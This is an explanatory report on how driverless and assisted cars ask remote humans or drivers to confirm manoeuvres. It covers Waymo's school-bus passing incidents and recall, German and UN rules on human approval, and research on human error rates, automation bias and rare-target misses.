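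Other drivers' behaviour is often good evidence, as when a Tesla follows another vehicle through a green light. In Austin it was misleading, because four drivers had passed the bus illegally before the assistant answered. An assistant who saw them may have concluded that the bus was not picking anyone up. The driver behind the Waymo car may then have taken its departure as a sign that it was fine to go, though the NTSB has not established either of these.

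### What investigators have not explained

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates what the NTSB has found, since the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the reason may lie in the picture on the screen, the question or the way the software used the answer.

The NTSB has not described what the assistant saw. Assistants can watch live video as well as see still pictures, but it isn't known whether this one watched video. If the assistant saw only a still picture, it may have been taken while the flashing lamps were dark. It should still have shown the stop arms, unless something was in the way. The first three vehicles drove between the bus and the Waymo car, so they may have hidden the arms for a moment.

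It is also unclear how long the assistant took to answer. Answering after one second would suggest that the assistant barely looked, while taking 20 seconds would suggest that the picture was hard to read.

The car's own estimate could shift much of the responsibility between the remote assistant and the software. If the software put the probability of active signals at 95% and asked only as a routine check, letting a single "No" override that estimate would be a serious design fault. If the estimate was 50%, the software had little evidence of its own to weigh against the answer.

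The NTSB also has not said whether anyone or anything checked the assistant's answer before the car moved. Waymo says its cars can reject an assistant's advice, but this one followed it while the stop arms were still out. Either the software had also misread the arms, or it gave the answer more weight than its own reading, or it did not compare the two.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation opened in January 2026, so the report may not appear until 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can recommend that Waymo and regulators make changes, but it can't order them to.

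### Two facts in one answer

The car's question covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "Yes" is correct only if both are true, so "no" is correct for a school bus with its signals off, a city bus letting passengers off, and an ambulance with flashing lights. The car should respond differently to the ambulance than to the buses, but it can't tell from a "no" which of the three it is facing.

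A wrong "No" also doesn't show what the assistant got wrong. The assistant in Austin may have mistaken the bus for another kind of vehicle, or recognised it and missed the signals. Better pictures of the whole vehicle would address the first mistake, and a closer view of the lamps and stop arms would address the second. Separate answers about the vehicle and its signals would have shown Waymo which mistake the assistant made.

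"Active signals" is also vague, because a school bus has turn signals, hazard lights, yellow lights that warn of a coming stop, red lights for the stop, and stop arms. An assistant who takes "signals" to mean lights might check the lights and miss an extended stop arm.

The wording doesn't allow for "I can't tell" as an answer, although the assistant's screen may have offered a button for that. Without one, an assistant with a poor view has to pick one of two definite answers. A person who looks for flashing lights and doesn't see any will naturally say "No", even if a passing van has blocked the view.

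In Austin, answering "No" let the car go. In Fairfield and Herbach's example of a doubtful traffic light, the question is whether the light is green, so "No" is the cautious answer. An assistant who handles both kinds of question has to remember which answer lets the car go in each case. Consistent wording would help, for instance by making "Yes" always mean that the car may go.

A safer version would ask separately about the red lights and the stop arms, with three buttons for each: active, inactive and can't tell. The car would move only if the assistant marked both as inactive, much as the overtaking drivers at Ulm University had to press "lane free". An assistant could still press two buttons without looking, but the separate questions would remove the ambiguity.

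Two questions take longer to answer than one, but the Waymo car had already stopped, so waiting would have done little harm. A school bus normally switches off its signals and drives away once the children are on board, which would have settled the matter without an assistant. A dark traffic light, by contrast, may stay dark for hours. Waiting indefinitely would fail only if the software couldn't tell that the bus was parked with its signals off. The car could then still need an assistant, but it would have no reason to ask in the first few seconds.

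The car could also get information from the bus. Koopman notes that Waymo could have used online tracking apps to avoid school buses. School Bus Fleet describes HAAS Alert's Safety Cloud, which lets bus operators warn approaching vehicles when a bus has stopped. This warning would not depend on the camera picture that the car and the assistant share. A car could stay stopped while it was receiving the warning, whatever the assistant had answered. It could not rely on the absence of a warning, because many buses don't have the equipment.

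### When the software drove on by itself

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the Austin assistant's mistake, and Waymo traced a group of those incidents to its software. The best-known case happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes it. A driverless car came out of a side street, facing the right-hand side of a bus that was letting students off. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm.

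NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only one report at the time, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo explained the fault in a December recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, and Waymo had deployed it widely by mid-September. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way.

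A car with this fault could recognise the bus, read its signals correctly and still go. A confirmation prompt about the signals would not have helped, because the car wasn't uncertain about them. In Austin, by contrast, the car asked about what it perceived, and a person gave the wrong answer.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, while investigating why more cars were passing school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated its cars so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for a school bus. It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated from 25 September to 14 November and reported no collisions.

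The Austin car was the same generation as the recalled cars, and the incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished the update. The main fix, as Waymo described it, does not change what a car does when an assistant tells it that a bus has no active signals. The update also included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo did not specify.

The incidents can't simply be divided into software errors before the recall and human errors after it. Waymo's recall notice contains nothing about remote assistants, but NHTSA had already asked about them in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, 40 days before the assistant in Michigan answered "No". NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which either the software or an assistant decides that a car may proceed. It also requested video of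 any remote assistance during the incidents and an account of how Waymo changes the assistants' screens.

### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district told NHTSA that five incidents occurred in November after Waymo had announced software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo was still updating its cars until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved the old software. But the incidents continued, and by late January the district had counted 23 since the start of the school year. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since the previous May (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

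The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January, two days after the East Oltorf Street case. It later added a third case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). It is not public whether the cars in these two later cases consulted an assistant.

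In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will examine what caused those later violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post interpreting the filing, adds that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many incidents came from faulty software and how many from remote assistants' wrong answers.

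Waymo told Reuters that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation can lead to a citation only if it is recorded. Austin's buses have cameras that record violations automatically, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses, as Koopman notes. Waymo's statement does not mention any change to the question or to the assistants' role in answering it. According to School Bus Fleet, the company has also been working with the Austin district on tests to learn more about school buses' lighting patterns. Those tests could help the software read the signals without asking an assistant.

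The district asked Waymo to stop driving in the mornings and afternoons while students were using the buses. Waymo refused and told Axios that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Koopman disagrees, and his rough calculation suggests Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Human drivers commit the vast majority of the thousands of violations Austin records each school year, but they also make up the vast majority of traffic.

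A fair comparison requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each of its cars had. With those counts and a record of which cars had asked for help, the regulator could also compare how often cars wrongly passed a bus with and without an assistant's answer. But cars probably ask for help in the harder cases, so a higher error rate with an assistant's answer would not prove that the assistants made things worse.

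### A red light in San Francisco

Two years before the Austin incident, a Waymo car reportedly drove into a junction on red because of a remote assistant's mistake. According to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA (2024), the car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco at 10:52 on a January morning when it began to move forward. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car. The car and the moped did not touch, and Waymo reported no injuries.

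The crash report is good evidence that the car moved on red, but it contains nothing about a remote assistant, so it can't confirm why. It also doesn't show whether the car had asked about the colour of the light, asked for permission to go, or received an instruction about something else, such as an obstacle in its lane. An assistant concentrating on a blocked lane could have told the car to continue without looking at the signal. In that case, improving the wording of questions about the light would not have prevented the error, because the car hadn't asked about the light.

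If the assistant did tell the car to go, the software could still have rejected the instruction, since a red light facing a waiting car is relatively easy for a camera to detect. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but that claim would be more convincing if the company explained why this car did not.

The case also shows how an assistant's mistake can disappear from crash statistics. The form lists the Waymo car's speed as 0 mph and its movement as "stopped", which was true by the time the moped slid to a halt. The fact that the car had just entered the junction on red appears only in the written description. A researcher who sorted the crashes by those two entries would find a stationary Waymo car and a moped rider who fell. Waymo filed the report only because a passenger in the car said that the moped might have been damaged, and it probably would not have filed one if the rider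 had stayed upright.

### Relying on the brakes

Once a wrong answer has set a car in motion, the last protection is the car's ability to detect people and brake. In San Francisco this kept the car from hitting the moped, but the rider still fell. Waymo made a similar point in the recall notice, telling NHTSA that the cars' sensors remained fully functional while the cars were passing school buses.

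This protection is weakest for a child who steps out from behind a large vehicle, one of the main dangers around a school bus. In Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, according to Blad. The collision apparently involved no school bus, and there is no report that an assistant played a part.

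Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That comparison may be reasonable for a car already driving down the street, but it doesn't apply to a car that has stopped for a school bus, which would hit nobody if it stayed put.

### Measuring how often assistants are wrong

Two known mistakes, out of an undisclosed number of answers, can't provide an error rate, and Waymo keeps its own measurements private.

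Waymo's trained assistants should have a much lower error rate than the participants in the Ulm sign experiments, who were untrained and were shown some obscure signs. But the assistants join in the middle of a scene, whereas a driver who was watching would have seen the bus pull up and its lights come on.

A company could test its assistants by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their ordinary work, without telling them which were recorded. Nobody on the road would be at risk, and the assistants would have no reason to be more careful than usual. The recordings should include the kinds of scenes that make cars ask, such as a bus in low sun or one half hidden by traffic. The company could then vary one thing at a time, for example by showing half of the assistants five seconds of earlier video, or by asking half of them about the lights and stop arms separately.

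The results would have to separate mistakes that let a car go when it should wait from mistakes that only delay it, because a single accuracy figure can hide the first kind. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test scenes show a school bus with active signals. An assistant who always answers "No" would be right 95% of the time but would send the car past all 50 buses.

Rare mistakes also take many tests to measure. If assistants wrongly released a car in one of every 1,000 scenes with an active bus, a company would still have a 5% chance of seeing no such mistake in 3,000 of these scenes. It would therefore need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to be reasonably confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000. If 50 of every 1,000 test scenes had an active bus, that would take 60,000 scenes. The company could use fewer scenes by showing active buses more often, but assistants who came to expect them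 might look more carefully than they do in ordinary work.

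## German and United Nations rules on human approval of a manoeuvre

Germany and the United Nations both have rules for cars that propose a manoeuvre and wait for a person to approve it. The German rules apply to driverless vehicles, so that person is usually outside the vehicle, while the UN rules apply to cars with a driver who supervises the automation.

### A stopped car proposes a way on

Germany added sections 1d to 1l on driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The government's online edition, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), gives the current wording, as amended in May 2026. Every driverless vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres but doesn't steer. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the principles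 of the 2021 law. A separate German draft ordinance, published by the European Commission (2024), covers remote driving.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past it is across a solid white line. The Act sets out this sequence:

1. The car recognises that it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It stops in the safest place it can and switches on its hazard lights.
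2. The car proposes one or more manoeuvres, such as crossing the line to pass the lorry, and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. If the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic, the supervisor must release it.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre by itself.

If the picture is too poor to judge, the supervisor has no duty to release the manoeuvre, and the car stays stopped with no time limit. The implementing ordinance, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), also requires the supervisor to investigate why the car stopped, and whether it had to, before letting it continue. If the stopped car itself endangers traffic, the ordinance requires its immediate removal from the road, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data. That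 exception would matter for a car blocking an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco, but the ordinance does not define "immediate" in minutes.

This sequence begins when the car can determine with enough certainty that continuing would break a rule, which it can't do if it can't tell whether a light is red or green. For other difficulties, the Act allows a second procedure, in which the car prompts the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre and then carries it out.

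In both procedures, the human decides what the car should do. The Act does not describe requests for just a fact, such as the colour of a light. Having to choose an action may make the supervisor's task harder, since participants in the ORIAS experiment made somewhat more mistakes when they chose an action than when they named a sign. However, a trained supervisor looking at the scene from a stopped car has more time than those participants had.

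The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. This is a stronger safeguard than allowing the car to reject advice, because the car cannot be approved without it. But the check covers only danger, and the sensors may not detect any in an illegal manoeuvre. If no child was in view, the check might not have stopped the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after a wrong answer.

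### Who may release a manoeuvre

The supervisor must have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering. The ordinance also requires training from the vehicle's manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle, and proof of reliability. A supervisor with more than three penalty points for traffic offences does not count as reliable.

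Supervisors may delegate their tasks to helpers, who don't need a degree but must have worked in transport or with motor vehicles for at least three years. The manufacturer must train these helpers at least once a year, and each course ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns in operation. Helpers who release manoeuvres also need a driving licence.

The helpers' practical test probably matters more to the quality of an answer than the supervisor's degree, because technical knowledge of vehicles doesn't help anyone see an oncoming cyclist behind a lorry. The ordinance's section on supervisors doesn't set a pass mark for the test or require it to include difficult camera pictures, so a company could meet the requirement with a test that uses only easy scenes.

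The ordinance's rules for keepers and supervisors also don't limit how many cars one supervisor may look after. The keeper, the person or company operating the vehicle, must show that someone can release manoeuvres at any time throughout the approved area. If this is no longer certain, the authority must withdraw its approval. A backlog like the one in San Francisco might break this rule, because cars would have to wait a long time for a release. However, authorities disregard unforeseeable events, such as force majeure, when they decide whether an area is suitable, and a company could argue that a large power cut is one of these.

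In its 2026 position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asks the government to let a company serve as technical supervisor, a role now limited to natural persons. Bitkom argues that an organisation with clearly assigned roles could manage larger fleets. This makes some sense, because a company can control staffing and the length of a queue, which one named engineer can't. But a named person has a personal reason to refuse a doubtful manoeuvre, and a company's staff might feel it less strongly. Lawmakers could keep a named person responsible for approving each manoeuvre and make the company answerable for waiting times.

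### Liability for a wrong release

Suppose the supervisor approves the manoeuvre around the lorry, and the car hits an oncoming cyclist. German law generally makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries caused by operating it, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The cyclist could therefore claim compensation from the keeper without first proving that the supervisor was careless.

The keeper must also take out liability insurance for the technical supervisor, according to the Library of Congress (2021). That insurance makes sense only if the supervisor can be personally liable, for instance for releasing a manoeuvre without looking at the data. The manufacturer could face a claim too, because it has to declare that the car meets the Act's technical requirements, which include refusing a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

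The dispute among these three might depend on what the supervisor could see. If the cyclist was not visible in the car's pictures, the supervisor could argue that the car was at fault. But the supervisor may release a manoeuvre only when the data allow a judgement, so the others could reply that the supervisor should have left the car standing.

The Act gives injured people a right to the stored data they need for a claim. This data includes the times of releases, the signal delay, and any commands and information sent to the car. The Act does not list the pictures the supervisor saw. Without them, a court would find it hard to tell whether the supervisor released a manoeuvre carelessly or reasonably relied on a misleading view.

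### Manoeuvres that the driver starts, confirms or only watches

UN Regulation No. 171 sets conditions for approving driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. UNECE (2024), the UN commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, classes them as Level 2.

The regulation's introduction, in the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, mentions three ways a manoeuvre can start. The driver can start it, for example by setting the indicator for a lane change. The system can propose it and wait for the driver to confirm, much as Tesla's cars wait for a press of the accelerator at a green light. Or the system can start it on its own, and a driver who disagrees has to intervene.

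Requiring confirmation changes what happens when the driver doesn't respond. If the driver is daydreaming, a car that requires confirmation for a lane change stays in its lane, while a car that initiates the manoeuvre itself moves into the next one.

The three kinds of manoeuvre also differ in who has to consider traffic rules. If the driver initiates a manoeuvre, the system only assists and doesn't ensure that the manoeuvre is legal. A system that initiates a manoeuvre must be designed to follow national traffic rules, although according to the introduction, full compliance may be impossible because the rules vary so much between countries. The introduction includes the same caveat for driver-confirmed manoeuvres.

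The driver remains responsible whether they or the system starts the manoeuvre, so they may be responsible for a lane change they neither requested nor approved. A confirmation prompt gives the driver a chance to refuse. It also leaves a record of approval, which could count against a driver who pressed the button out of habit.

### How the UN rules changed by 2026

Governments amend UN regulations in numbered series and smaller supplements, and several versions of Regulation No. 171 exist side by side. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a 2025 amendment removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres to avoid misunderstanding, because the task force working on the regulation had not yet proposed allowing such manoeuvres.

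The next major revision, the 02 series, brought back system-initiated manoeuvres. It also extended hands-off driving and tightened the rules on monitoring the driver. Governments adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative had welcomed the draft's stricter driver monitoring but feared that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would make driver assistance too similar to automated driving. The track experiment by Victor and colleagues supports this concern, because some drivers watched the road as required and still failed to act.

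Requiring confirmation would not remove this problem, since drivers in the Ulm overtaking experiment gave wrong approvals. The argument for confirmation is that an inattentive driver may not press anything, and the car then will not carry out the manoeuvre.

A supplement to the older 01 series, proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), would also let cars drive without asking the driver to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 87 metres in 2.4 seconds, the median time drivers at Ulm took to approve a manoeuvre on clear roads.

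In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers describe how the car behaves if it detects during a manoeuvre that the driver is disengaged, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). This is sensible because a driver can approve a lane change and then look at a phone. Abandoning the manoeuvre halfway may be as dangerous as finishing it, so the right behaviour depends on the traffic.

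### What the rules expect of the human

The German supervisor and the driver under the UN regulation start from opposite positions:

| | German technical supervisor | Driver under UN Regulation No. 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention before the request | Need not watch the car continuously | Must supervise throughout |
| Car's state in the typical case | Stopped with hazard lights on | Driving |
| If the person does not approve | The car stays stopped | A driver-confirmed manoeuvre does not begin |
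| Protection against a wrong approval | The car must refuse a manoeuvre that endangers people | The driver must keep supervising and intervene |

Under the German rules, the supervisor isn't expected to know anything about the scene in advance, so the car has to supply the data. The car stops first, which removes most of the time pressure on the supervisor but shifts it to the people stuck behind the car. The Act also requires the car to give the supervisor enough time when it asks for a manoeuvre, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds, so manufacturers have to decide how much is enough. In the experiments at Ulm, answers to even simple questions often took four to six seconds.

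Under the UN regulation, the driver is supposed to know the scene already, which would justify allowing little time to answer. However, Vasta and Biondi found that drivers look away more when the car steers and controls its speed. A prompt designed for a watchful driver may therefore reach someone who, like the German supervisor, has to assess the scene from scratch, but in a moving car.

German law also recognises an intermediate role, the Level 3 driver, who may turn away from the traffic but must respond promptly to a takeover request. Here too, the Act requires "sufficient" time but sets no figure.

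### Response times, reporting and proof

In June 2026, governments also adopted a new UN regulation and a parallel global technical regulation on automated driving systems, which drive without supervision. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN regulation is number 185, and late changes affected its requirements for fallback and data recording. An agenda for follow-up work, posted on the same website, includes monitoring and reporting of cars in service. The website's summaries do not mention a response time for remote assistants, but the full regulation may still set one.

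In early 2026, the United States had no federal limit on the signal delay for remote assistance. San Francisco wants California to require public reports on robotaxi stops. These would reveal late answers from remote assistants, because a car stands still while it waits for one. They would miss most wrong answers, because a car that receives a wrong "go" drives on, so there is no stop to report.

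In December 2025, the European Commission's research centre proposed requiring reports on system-initiated manoeuvres that happen while the driver is disengaged, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*. Regulators could also ask how often drivers approved a manoeuvre without having looked at the road. That count would not include drivers who looked but misjudged the gap.

The German ordinance requires manufacturers to have each relevant technical requirement tested at least in simulation, including the car's ability to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. Together, the test cases must be suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver.

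The German rules require qualifications, training and records for the human supervisor, but they do not require anyone to measure the supervisor's error rate. Keepers must store the number and times of releases, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority may collect these data and pass the non-personal part to universities. Researchers could use the data to work out how often cars need help. To find out how often the supervisor was right, they would also need to know what was on the road at each release and how many proposals supervisors refused, but the Act does not include either in its list of stored data.

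## When asking a human reduces errors and when it adds them

A company that recorded what was really on the road each time a car asked a human could count the errors that human answers prevent and the errors they add. Both counts depend on how often the human and the car are wrong, and on what the car would have done without an answer.

### Ten thousand invented prompts

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 prompts, the car either may go or must stop at each one, and its best guess is wrong 2% of the time. The human is wrong 12.5% of the time, the share of objects that participants mislabelled on the touchscreen in the CooperationCaptcha experiment. We assume that the human errs equally often in both directions and independently of the car.

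If the car's best guess is always "go", going is right at 9,800 prompts and wrong at 200. A car that follows its guess makes 200 false gos. If it follows the human instead, it makes 25 false gos (12.5% of 200) and 1,225 false stops (12.5% of 9,800). If the best guess is always "stop", the numbers change places:

| Car's best guess | What the car follows | False gos | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
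| Go | Its own guess | 200 | 0 |
| Go | The human's answer | 25 | 1,225 |
| Stop | Its own guess | 0 | 200 |
| Stop | The human's answer | 1,225 | 25 |

The human makes 1,250 errors in either case, over six times as many as the car. The kind of error matters as well as the total, which alone would rule out asking in both cases. If the car leans towards going, asking prevents 175 of the 200 false gos but causes many unnecessary stops. If the car leans towards stopping, asking causes 1,225 false gos, while the car alone would make none.

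Preventing 175 false gos while adding 1,225 false stops is worthwhile if a false go does, on average, more than seven times as much harm as a false stop. That is plausible at a traffic light, where a false go can put the car in front of cross traffic and most false stops delay it by a few seconds. For the car that leans towards stopping, asking is worthwhile only if a false stop does more than seven times as much harm as a false go.

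The same comparison works for other rates. Let p be the probability that the car's guess is wrong, h the human's error rate, and k the harm of a false go divided by the harm of a false stop. Asking about a "go" reduces expected harm if k × p/(1 − p) is greater than h/(1 − h). Asking about a "stop" reduces it if p/(1 − p) is greater than k × h/(1 − h).

With h at 12.5%, h/(1 − h) is one seventh. If a false go is ten times as harmful as a false stop, the car should ask about a "go" whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1.4%, but about a "stop" only if that chance exceeds 59%. A "stop" that was wrong more than half the time would not be the car's best guess, so this car should never let the human's unchecked "go" overrule its "stop".

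If a car asks only in doubtful cases, its own guess will be wrong at far more than 2% of prompts. If it guesses "go" and is wrong half the time, following its guess produces 5,000 false gos in 10,000 prompts. Following the human's answers instead produces 625 false gos and 625 false stops, so asking removes three-quarters of the errors. The car can pick out such cases only if it is well calibrated, because an overconfident car underestimates p and asks too rarely.

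### Why most "go" answers can be wrong

When the car leans towards stopping, the human answers "go" 1,400 times, and 1,225 of those answers, or seven in eight, are wrong, even though the human is right 87.5% of the time overall. This happens because going is right at only 200 of the 10,000 prompts, which leaves 9,800 chances to say "go" wrongly. A human with an error rate of 1% would still say "go" 296 times and be wrong 98 times, or about a third of the time.

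The car therefore needs a way to check a "go" answer before it moves. If its sensors caught nine out of ten wrong "go" answers, 123 false gos would remain. If a false go is ten times as harmful as a false stop, the check would have to catch 98.6% of wrong "go" answers before asking reduced the total harm. Sensors might manage this for some questions about pedestrians, but they could hardly do so for a light that the car couldn't read. In Austin, nothing stopped the Waymo car from going after an assistant wrongly answered "No".

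The table counts every false stop as equally bad, but a car that has stopped can look again and go a few seconds later. At an unlit signal during a power cut, looking again may not help, and the harm to the traffic behind grows with each minute of waiting. A car could reasonably be designed not to act on a single human "go" at first, but to act on one later, when waiting has become more dangerous than going.

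### Copying the car's guess

The example assumed that the human's errors are independent of the car's. But a prompt such as "Is the light green?" may reveal the car's guess, and the human may agree with it. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

Suppose the car leans towards going and the human copies its "go" half the time. At the 200 prompts where the car should stop, copying produces 100 false gos, and the human misjudges another 12 or 13 of the rest. The total rises from 25 to about 113. Copying also halves the false stops, to about 613, because the car's "go" is usually right.

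The human's accuracy therefore improves from 87.5% to 92.8%, while the number of false gos more than quadruples. A company that scored its remote assistants only on the share of correct answers would prefer the ones who copied. It could avoid this by separately scoring the prompts where the car was wrong.

Aviation provides some evidence that people accept bad suggestions. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a study in which a computer proposed flight plans. Pilots often followed risky proposals when the computer had not accounted for where dangerous weather was heading. Olson attributes this kind of error to the computer's reasoning, which can be too complex for a pilot to assess. The colour of a traffic light is much easier to assess, so drivers would probably copy the car's suggestion less often, at least when the light is clearly visible.

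A car can also mislead people by pointing at the wrong thing. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite an earlier experiment in which markers on road videos were meant to show people where a danger was about to appear. Correct markers helped people find the danger faster, even when only half the markers were correct, but wrong markers made people much less accurate. Similarly, a car that highlights the traffic light for a neighbouring lane could get a correct answer about the wrong light.

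### Red lights that people rarely see

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If a car asks at every light and "go" is nearly always right, the lights at which the driver should say "stop" are rare targets.

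Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested the effect with dashcam videos. In their first experiment, 16 licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 watched clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each showed a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. They learned after each answer whether it was right. A further 32 drivers saw hazards even less often:

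| Share of clips with a hazard | Hazards missed | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | First 16 drivers |
| 4% | 39.7% | First 16 drivers |
| 10% | 36.6% | Further 32 drivers |
| 1% | 56.9% | Further 32 drivers |

Each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so that figure is less certain than the others.

When hazards became rare, the first group also called fewer safe clips hazardous, with the share falling from 8.6% to 1.4%. Kosovicheva and colleagues found that the drivers' ability to tell hazardous clips from safe ones (their sensitivity) hardly changed, but the amount of evidence they required before reporting a hazard (their criterion) became much stricter.

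Over the 10,000 prompts of a car that leans towards going, this shift would cut the human's total errors to about a quarter but more than double the false gos. The error rates from the session with frequent hazards would produce 36 false gos and 843 false stops, while those from the 4% session would produce 79 false gos and 137 false stops. The stricter criterion is an improvement unless a false go is more than about 16 times as harmful as a false stop, which it may well be at a busy junction.

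These rates probably overstate how often a driver would miss a red light when prompted. A driver usually has several seconds to answer, the light grows larger as the car approaches, and the prompt can show where to look. But the participants had nothing else to do, whereas a driver may have just put down a phone. Kosovicheva and colleagues also cite a driving-simulator experiment in which people took longer to notice buses or motorcycles when that kind of vehicle was rare. If the car can't wait long for an answer, such a delay can be as bad as a miss.

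Danger gives only limited protection against overlooking a hazard such as a red light. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with ratings from 48 other drivers of how dangerous each clip looked. When drivers received feedback after every answer, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of the hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. They still missed fewer of these than of the milder hazards, and some of the misses may have been slips of the finger. When participants could correct their answers, the effect of rarity on the most dangerous clips was too small to distinguish from chance.

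People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare, even if they often see other kinds. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. But a remote assistant who answers "stop" many times a day could still be poor at recognising a school bus with active signals if one appears only every few weeks.

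### The feedback people get

The low-prevalence effect depends partly on the feedback people get about their mistakes. When Kosovicheva and colleagues gave no feedback after each clip, participants missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of frequent ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When feedback came only after a missed hazard, the figures were 25.6% and 16.1%. Song and Wolfe's more detailed analysis found a small effect even without feedback, so removing feedback may weaken the effect but not eliminate it.

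Without feedback, rarity can even push people the other way. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe experiments in which people counted more doubtful cases as targets when clear examples became rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, a conference poster (Cox, 2026), is about how feedback affects the two opposing tendencies. In a car, counting more doubtful cases would lead to extra false stops, since a driver who had not seen a red light for a while might start to doubt green ones.

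Drivers get feedback mostly about false stops. Someone behind may honk if a driver lets the car stop at a green light, but a driver who sends it through a red light when no cross traffic is coming may never notice the mistake. Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect that drivers become less likely to respond to a real hazard because they so often find they did not need to brake. Remote assistants could get better feedback, because a company can review the video later and tell them about every wrong "go".

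### Warnings that are usually unnecessary

If a driver takes a prompt as a sign that the car may be wrong, every prompt at a correctly read light is a false alarm. A car using the hypothetical classifier that misreads 440 of 10,000 lights would give 9,560 false alarms if it asked at every light. People who get many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They may also habituate, or gradually stop noticing the alarms.

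Song and Wolfe tested warnings with and without false alarms in 2026. In the first experiment, 46 drivers aged 18 to 25 watched road videos that all contained a hazard and pressed a key to show which side it was on. Half of the videos had no warning sounds. In the other half, three short beeps accompanied four out of five hazards. Drivers responded faster with the beeps, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. They responded fastest when the beeps came half a second before the hazard, but they then chose the wrong side slightly more often.

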